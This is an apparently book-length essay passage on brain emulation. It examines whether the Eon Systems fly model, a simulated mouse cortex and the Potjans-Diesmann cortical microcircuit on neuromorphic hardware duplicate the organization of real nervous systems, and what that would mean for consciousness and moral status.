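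In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team, which includes Shiu, connected his brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and to a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program calculates which taste and touch neurons the virtual world would stimulate, updates the brain model, and converts the activity of a few neurons into commands for the body. Some of these neurons control turning, one controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding. Flies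 have more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The team set by hand how strongly each selected neuron affects movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Signals from the visual model reach the brain model but have little effect on behaviour.

The simulated body improves on a brain model that receives fixed stimulation, because the fly's movements change the signals it receives, as they would for a real fly. But this feedback passes through software that isn't a copy of anything in a fly. A real fly's legs depend on circuits in its nerve cord, which contains about 33,000 neurons, and the brain model includes none of those neurons.

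The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body that can already balance, walk and groom hides the brain model's errors, because almost any signal will make it do something that looks like a fly's behaviour. On this account, the connectome works as a switch that starts routines written elsewhere. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that the simple environment may leave only one sensible action at each moment, in which case success there would show little about how the brain model makes decisions.

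Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington supported the criticism by connecting a simulation of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked like a fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Nothing in the worm's wiring is specific to walking on six legs, so the realistic walking must have come from the trained network and the body.

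The brain in Eon's fly may still matter, despite the demonstration. Eon used experiments on real flies to choose its connections, and the wiring of the underlying brain model had mattered in the shuffling test. But nobody has published a similar comparison for the fly with a body. Srinivas Turaga, who studies connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that a random network attached to the same body might also produce a walking fly. Shiu largely accepted the point, saying the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

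Engineers may soon be able to copy more of the loop between nervous system and body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a map, published in June 2026, of the fly's entire nervous system and its interactions with the rest of the body. The map suggests that distributed local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour. If so, an emulation of the brain alone, however detailed its neurons, lacks components that help determine what a fly does.

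### A simulated mouse cortex

The largest detailed model of a mammal's cortex omits different features. In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) reports that it has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. According to the Allen Institute, the model divides each branching neuron into many compartments and tracks the ion flow and voltage in each. The researchers ran it in a resting state.

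Each cell therefore has far more state variables than a cell in the fly model, roughly those of level 5. The connections are much less certain. The largest piece of mouse cortex that anyone has mapped densely at the level of synapses is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons, so the great majority of the model's 26 billion connections must be estimates from partial data. Their general pattern may be realistic, but the organization almost certainly doesn't match that of any actual mouse's cortex.

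Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work and is one of Zanichelli's co-authors, told GeekWire that building a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He said the result showed what is technically feasible, and that biological realism would require far more data. Simulations that approach the size of a human brain have the same limitation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, they use simplified cells and serve mainly to test the hardware.

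Even with perfect wiring, the model would lack the thalamus and the brainstem, so the principle wouldn't imply that it has a mouse's experiences. At most, it would share whatever experiences a mouse's cortex has on its own, and only while it was in the same states as that cortex. The slow waves in isolated human hemispheres suggest that it wouldn't be in those states unless engineers replaced the missing boundary signals. Artificial input would have the same limits as a recording if it didn't respond to the model the way the thalamus responds to the cortex.

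### Why passing the tests isn't enough

The fly model was right about most of the behaviour that researchers tested, and later models will do better. But even a perfect score would not show that a model satisfies the grain clause, because the clause concerns everything the original is disposed to do, including in conditions that nobody tests.

Suppose a motor neuron fires only when a hungry fly tastes sugar, but a model of it responds to sugar alone. If researchers test only hungry flies, the model will be right every time, even though it lacks a variable that helps determine the behaviour. Shiu's team did starve or dehydrate flies before several of its experiments, since a fly that has eaten and drunk its fill has little reason to respond.

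Limited tests can support general conclusions if they are varied, but the tests of the fly model weren't a varied sample of what a fly can do. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming because other researchers had already identified the relevant inputs and outputs. The team warns that the model will probably do badly on circuits with constant background inhibition or extensive neuromodulation. Most of the predictions also concerned whether a neuron or behaviour responds at all, and the team doesn't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate.

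A model can also produce the right behaviour without copying how the brain produces it, as Brunton's worm-driven fly shows. It may succeed because of its body, its training or the simplicity of its surroundings. Even a perfect match in behaviour would not show that a model shares the brain's causal organization, since a giant lookup table could achieve one.

The Carboncopies Foundation therefore wants developers to compare a model's neurons with those of the living animal. This is a better test, but a match isn't conclusive either. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a machine-learning system that learned to predict the next frames of neural activity in a zebrafish larva from about two hours of recordings of some 70,000 neurons. It has no information about how the neurons connect and no model of the fish's senses or movements. If it predicted ordinary activity perfectly, it would match the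 fish's internal states without copying their causes.

Interventions are more revealing, because they test what a system would do under other conditions. Researchers can switch a neuron on or off in both the animal and the model, then compare the effects on the other neurons. A fly with 140,000 neurons has nearly 20 billion ordered pairs to test, but only about 0.01 per cent of pairs share a synapse. According to Zanichelli's team, Pospisil and colleagues suggest concentrating on those, which leaves about two million. This shortcut assumes that neurons affect each other mainly through synapses. Neuropeptides can spread beyond synapses, and Shiu and colleagues cite work on the roundworm in which wiring alone was a poor predictor of how activity spreads. A thorough test would also have to repeat the interventions in animals that were hungry, asleep or trained, because a variable missing from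 the model may have no effect in a given condition.

### Sandberg's rule

Developers will run emulations long before anyone completes such tests. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, notes that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. Researchers who would need a good reason to cause a mouse pain would then also need one to run the corresponding process in an emulated mouse.

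People can follow Sandberg's rule without proving that the emulation is conscious or choosing a theory of consciousness. Organizational invariance would justify the rule for a complete emulation. But the rule also covers cases in which nobody knows whether the emulation matches the brain closely enough, which makes it a rule about caution. Organizational invariance can't justify it for models that are clearly incomplete.

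One difficulty is deciding which models the rule covers. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the word "emulation" for a model that contains all of a system's relevant properties. On that definition, neither the fly model nor the mouse cortex model is an emulation, so the rule would not apply to them. On a looser definition, it would apply to almost any network patterned on an animal, even a very crude one.

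It can also be unclear what a partial emulation is a copy of. The mouse cortex simulation could correspond to a mouse, which can certainly suffer, or to a cortex cut off from the rest of the brain, which may feel nothing. A model with a worm's nervous system and a fly's body raises the same problem. This matters in practice because the University of Electro-Communications expects the mouse model to help researchers study epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease. Such work is appealing partly because it avoids harming animals, and researchers would lose some of that benefit if they had to treat every simulated seizure as if it were a mouse's.

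The rule could also be too weak, because it takes the original's mental life as a guide, and a faulty copy might enter states that the original never enters. In the fly model, changing the assumed sign of one transmitter removed the effect of bitter tastes. In a more complete emulation, a similar mistake might remove whatever normally limits pain. The philosopher Chomanski, building on Sandberg's work, examines how emulated people and animals might be vulnerable and suffer. A partial emulation could also be vulnerable because it might lack the part of the brain needed to show distress.

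These objections don't defeat the rule for an emulation with measured wiring, realistic cells and an animal's full range of behaviour. A developer who wanted to treat such an emulation as a mere program would have to explain which missing variable justifies doing so. Current fly and mouse models fall far short of this, because some of the parts they lack are known to affect animals' behaviour and whether they are awake.

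## What does a neuromorphic copy of a cortical microcircuit duplicate?

The fly model copies the connections of one particular brain. Nobody has mapped enough mammalian cortex to do the same for a mouse or a person, so researchers often build networks whose connections match the cortex only on average. The most widely used network of this kind represents a tiny patch of cortex, and several groups have run it on neuromorphic hardware. The implications of organizational invariance for this network depend on whether two networks with the same averages but different individual connections have the same organization.

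### A patch of one square millimetre

A cortical microcircuit is the network of neurons beneath a small area of the cortex's surface. The neurons lie in layers, and their basic arrangement is similar across cortical areas and species, so many neuroscientists think of the microcircuit as a building block of cortex. *The Cell-Type Specific Cortical Microcircuit* (Potjans and Diesmann, 2012) describes a model of the circuit under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses.

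The network's size is a compromise, because neurons in a much smaller network can't have both a realistic number of synapses and a realistic chance of connecting to each neighbour. According to the preprint of *The cell-type specific connectivity of the local cortical network explains prominent features* (Potjans and Diesmann, 2011), a network of 80,000 neurons includes more than 85 per cent of the synapses that cortical neurons receive from nearby cells, while one of 10,000 neurons includes about 20 per cent.

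The model has four layers, each with one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons:

| Layer | Excitatory neurons | Inhibitory neurons | Excitatory firing rate in the model (spikes per second) | Rate measured in the touch area of awake rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 20,683 | 5,834 | 0.86 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 21,915 | 5,479 | 4.45 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4,850 | 1,065 | 7.59 | 2 to 3 |
| 6 | 14,395 | 2,948 | 1.09 | 0.5 |

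The model's neurons fire two to three times as fast as the rat's, but the layers rank in the same order by firing rate. Rates recorded in other areas and species vary, and some are closer to the model's.

Each neuron has a voltage V and an incoming current I, which obey

dV/dt = (E − V + RI)/T and dI/dt = −I/τ

The resting voltage E is −65 millivolts, the resistance R is 40 megaohms, T is 10 milliseconds and τ is 0.5 milliseconds. If V reaches −50 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and can't fire again for 2 milliseconds. These are the fly model's equations with different constants. A typical excitatory spike raises the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.15 millivolts, so about 100 of them must arrive together to make a resting neuron fire. An inhibitory spike lowers the voltage by four times as much.

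### Connections drawn at random

Potjans and Diesmann took their connection data mainly from electrical recordings of pairs of neurons in slices of rat and cat cortex, and from reconstructed neurons from the visual cortex of cats. The two sources gave different connection probabilities, partly because the slice recordings tested neurons no more than about 0.1 millimetres apart, while the reconstructed fibres ran for up to 4 millimetres. Potjans and Diesmann fitted a curve for how the chance of a connection falls with distance, used it to scale both sets of data to one square millimetre, corrected some values with evidence from other methods, and averaged the results.

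The result is a list of 64 connection probabilities, one for each ordered pair of populations. For example, an inhibitory neuron in layer 5 has a 37 per cent chance of contacting any given excitatory neuron in that layer. An excitatory neuron in layer 2/3 has a 10 per cent chance of contacting another excitatory neuron in that layer. Inhibitory neurons in layer 6 contact only neurons in their own layer.

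A computer turns these probabilities into connections. INM-6's *Cortical Microcircuit (Potjans & Diesmann, 2014)*, the reference description that a German research institute maintains, gives the rule. If a population of N neurons contacts a population of M neurons with probability C, the number of synapses between them is

K = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − 1/(NM))

For synapses among the excitatory neurons of layer 2/3, N and M are both 20,683 and C is 0.1009, so K is about 45 million. The computer picks a sender and a receiver at random for each synapse, regardless of where they lie within the patch. The same pair can be picked more than once, and a neuron can connect to itself.

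Because the connections are drawn at random, neurons of the same type receive different numbers of inputs and behave differently. In layer 2/3, most excitatory neurons fire less than once a second, but a few fire more than five times a second. Which neurons fire most depends on the draw.

### Random spikes in place of the brain

The circuit also needs signals from the rest of the brain. Potjans and Diesmann found that the model has 0.74 times as many synapses as anatomists counted in the same amount of cortex, which implies that about 26 per cent of the synapses get their signals from elsewhere. Other estimates are higher. The reference description gives each neuron between 1,500 and 2,900 outside inputs, about 35 per cent of all the synapses in the model. In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) estimate that only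 about half of a neuron's synapses arise within the circuit.

In the original model, each outside synapse delivers spikes at random times, averaging 8 a second. An excitatory neuron in layer 2/3 has 1,600 such synapses, so it receives about 12,800 of these spikes a second. Potjans and Diesmann also tried replacing the spikes with a constant current, and the firing was similar. The reference version now uses the constant current because it takes less computation and is exactly repeatable.

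Random spikes and constant currents break the loop between the patch and the rest of the brain, just as a signal that is held constant or replayed does. Unlike a recording, random spikes also don't reproduce the values that the real signals had on one occasion.

The substitutes do keep the circuit active. Without enough outside input, the model doesn't enter the state its designers wanted, in which neurons fire irregularly and mostly out of step, as they do in awake animals. The isolated hemispheres had no such substitute and produced slow waves. The model's wake-like activity therefore comes partly from an input its designers chose to produce it, and isn't evidence that a real patch of cortex would stay in this state by itself.

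### From twenty times too slow to twenty times faster

Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips whose elements act like spiking neurons. In some systems, each neuron has its own electronic circuit. In others, many small processors calculate what the neurons would do and send one another brief messages that serve as spikes. SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, is the second kind, and *Building on models* reports that it can connect up to a million processor cores.

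Van Albada and colleagues ran the microcircuit model on SpiNNaker, the model's first run on neuromorphic hardware. They used 217 chips and gave each neuron-simulating core up to 80 neurons. They also ran the model with NEST, a program for ordinary computers, and used an especially precise version of NEST as the standard for comparison. Each run covered ten seconds of the circuit's activity in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and they discarded the first second.

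The comparison covered how often the neurons in each of the eight populations fired, how irregular the intervals between their spikes were, and how strongly the spikes of different neurons were correlated. The distributions matched closely on the two machines. The remaining differences were about as large as those between two runs of the precise NEST simulation with different random numbers, which changed the wiring, the starting voltages and the random input.

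SpiNNaker needed 200 seconds to simulate those ten. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, describe how other groups then competed to run the model faster:

| Hardware | Year of result | Speed compared with a living circuit |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 20 times slower |
| SpiNNaker, with better software | 2019 | The same |
| IBM INC-3000, made of reprogrammable chips | 2022 | 4 times faster |
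| neuroAIx, made of reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 20 times faster |
| BrainScaleS, with an analogue circuit for each neuron | 2025 | 10,000 times faster, but only for a reduced version of the model |

*Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* describes the second SpiNNaker result, and *neuroAIx-Framework* describes the fastest run of the complete model in the table. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) uses the full model to test chips that keep memory beside their processors.

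If Maudlin is right that a slow machine can carry out the same computation as a fast one, these speeds make no difference to what the hardware duplicates. They do matter for the boundary signals, because a circuit that runs 20 times slower than real time can't exchange live signals with a body or a living brain. A circuit that runs in real time could, if somebody built the connection.

The competition also showed that the tests can detect little of the circuit's detail. Senk and colleagues report that the correlation measures stay the same if all synapses between two populations have the same strength instead of individual strengths. The IBM machine didn't have to store the connections, because it could regenerate them from a formula when needed. Regenerating connections doesn't matter for organizational invariance, because each neuron still affects the same others in the same way, but making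 the strengths equal changes how the neurons depend on one another.

### Same statistics, different organization

Suppose an engineer runs the model twice, and the computer draws new connections the second time. The two networks agree in every statistic that van Albada and colleagues measured. But they are not functional isomorphs at the level of neurons, for the same reason that an organoid won't match a patch of brain by accident. The odds against two independent draws giving the same 45 million synapses within layer 2/3 are a number with more than 50 million digits.

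An engineer could avoid this by loading the same connections into both machines. Two identical machines with the same connections, starting state and constant input would be isomorphs, and if either had experiences, the principle would imply that the other had the same ones. Different kinds of machines would still differ slightly. For example, SpiNNaker stores a typical excitatory strength of 0.0878 nanoamperes as 0.0869 or 0.0859, depending on the population. Because of such differences, van Albada and colleagues compare only the statistics of the whole circuit's spikes.

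Neither network is an isomorph of a real patch of cortex. A real patch would have these connections only by an equally extraordinary accident, and the probabilities behind them are averages over cats and rats. The populations are also simplified. The original model has one type of inhibitory neuron per layer, while *Connectivity concepts in neuronal network modeling* describes a variant with three types. The original also has no chemical modulators, and its synapses never change strength. As with the fly model, these missing variables might matter even if the wiring were perfect.

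Shuffling the fly model's connection strengths almost always disabled its feeding circuit, but redrawing every connection in the cortical model has no comparable effect because that model performs no particular task. Senk and colleagues note that their benchmark, unlike others in brain-inspired computing, doesn't measure how well a system performs a task. Agreement between two runs therefore shows that the engineers simulated the same statistical model, but not whether either run could do what a patch of cortex does for an animal.

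Researchers also disagree about whether a processor that calculates the states of many neurons has the neurons' causal structure. It can on Chalmers's account, but not on Tononi's integrated information theory.

### The grain of eight populations

The two runs do match at a coarser grain, where each population is one component, its average activity is the component's state, and the populations' influences on one another are the rules. This is about level 3 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. Two randomly wired networks would agree at this grain, at least approximately, with or without a stimulus. Potjans and Diesmann gave the model a 10-millisecond burst of signals from 902 simulated thalamic neurons. Activity peaked first in layer 4, then in layers 6 and 5, and last in layer 2/3, and this pattern was consistent across 100 networks with different connections and inputs.

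Most of the circuit is unnecessary at this level of detail. Senk and colleagues report that a mean-field theory, which replaces individual neurons with population averages, reproduces the average activity and its fluctuations. *NNMT* presents a software tool that calculates the eight firing rates this way, without simulating spikes.

The reference description includes a method for shrinking the network. If an engineer keeps a quarter of each neuron's synapses and doubles their strength, the variance of the neuron's input doesn't change, because it depends on the number of synapses times the square of their strength (¼ × 2² = 1). The average input depends on the number times the strength, so it falls by half (¼ × 2 = ½), and a constant current can supply the rest. The firing rates then stay about the same. BrainScaleS ran a reduced version of the model. Senk and colleagues still value the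 full-sized network because it removes the uncertainty about how such reductions affect the activity.

If this grain were fine enough for organizational invariance, the full network of 77,169 neurons, the reduced network and a short program with eight linked equations would all have the same experiences, as long as they also responded alike to new inputs.

For most purposes, a description in terms of eight averages fails the grain requirement for parts of a brain, because the output of a patch of cortex includes which of its neurons fire. In the primary visual cortex, for instance, different neurons respond most strongly to edges at different angles, so a vertical edge and a horizontal one can produce the same average activity while sending different signals to other areas. The eight averages would then be the same for both edges, although a person can easily tell them apart.

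Even the theories of consciousness that seem most compatible with a coarse grain don't identify experience with the average activity of cell populations. In global workspace theory, brain areas broadcast information about a particular stimulus, and in Lamme's theory they send it back and forth. Population averages lose most of that information. Under integrated information theory, the relevant grain could in principle be coarser than neurons, but only if the coarser units constrained one another more than the neurons did.

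Slow waves and the perturbational complexity index are statistical measures that distinguish wakefulness from deep sleep in people. This could support a more limited claim, that statistics determine whether a brain is awake or in deep sleep, though not what it experiences. But Cecconi and colleagues' objection to applying such measures to unfamiliar systems holds here too, so matching statistics wouldn't show that a random network is conscious.

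### A quarter of a million patches

The human cortex has roughly 20 billion neurons, about the same number as 260,000 copies of the model. If that many copies ran side by side, each with its own random input, they would have as many neurons as a human cortex but no organization larger than a patch, so at most they would repeat whatever experience a single patch has.

Connecting the patches would change more. Signals from other patches could replace some of the random spikes, and because those signals would depend on what each patch had sent out, they would begin to restore the broken loops. Connections between patches could also support processes that a single patch is too small to support, such as feedback from one cortical area to another or the broadcasting that global workspace theory requires.

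Senk and colleagues describe a model of the macaque visual cortex that uses an adapted version of the microcircuit for each of 32 areas. *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex* reports that about 32 per cent of each neuron's inputs still come from outside the model. One reason is that the model includes only a single patch of one square millimetre from each area. It also leaves out the non-visual parts of the brain.

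Adding more patches would reduce that share, but it wouldn't correct the wiring. If the engineer also draws the connections between patches at random, the larger network still matches a brain only in its statistics. The whole-cortex simulation of the mouse has much the same limitation. Moving toward an isomorph of a particular person's brain would require that person's connections, at every scale where they make a difference.

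A tiled network might also acquire specific wiring by learning. Senk and colleagues note that simulations are now fast enough to study learning in the full microcircuit, with synapses that change strength. If a large network of this kind had senses and a body, its activity could strengthen some connections and weaken others, as experience does in a developing brain. It might then do many things that a brain does. But its wiring would come from its own history, and the more it worked like a brain, the less reason there would be to regard it as a copy of any existing one.
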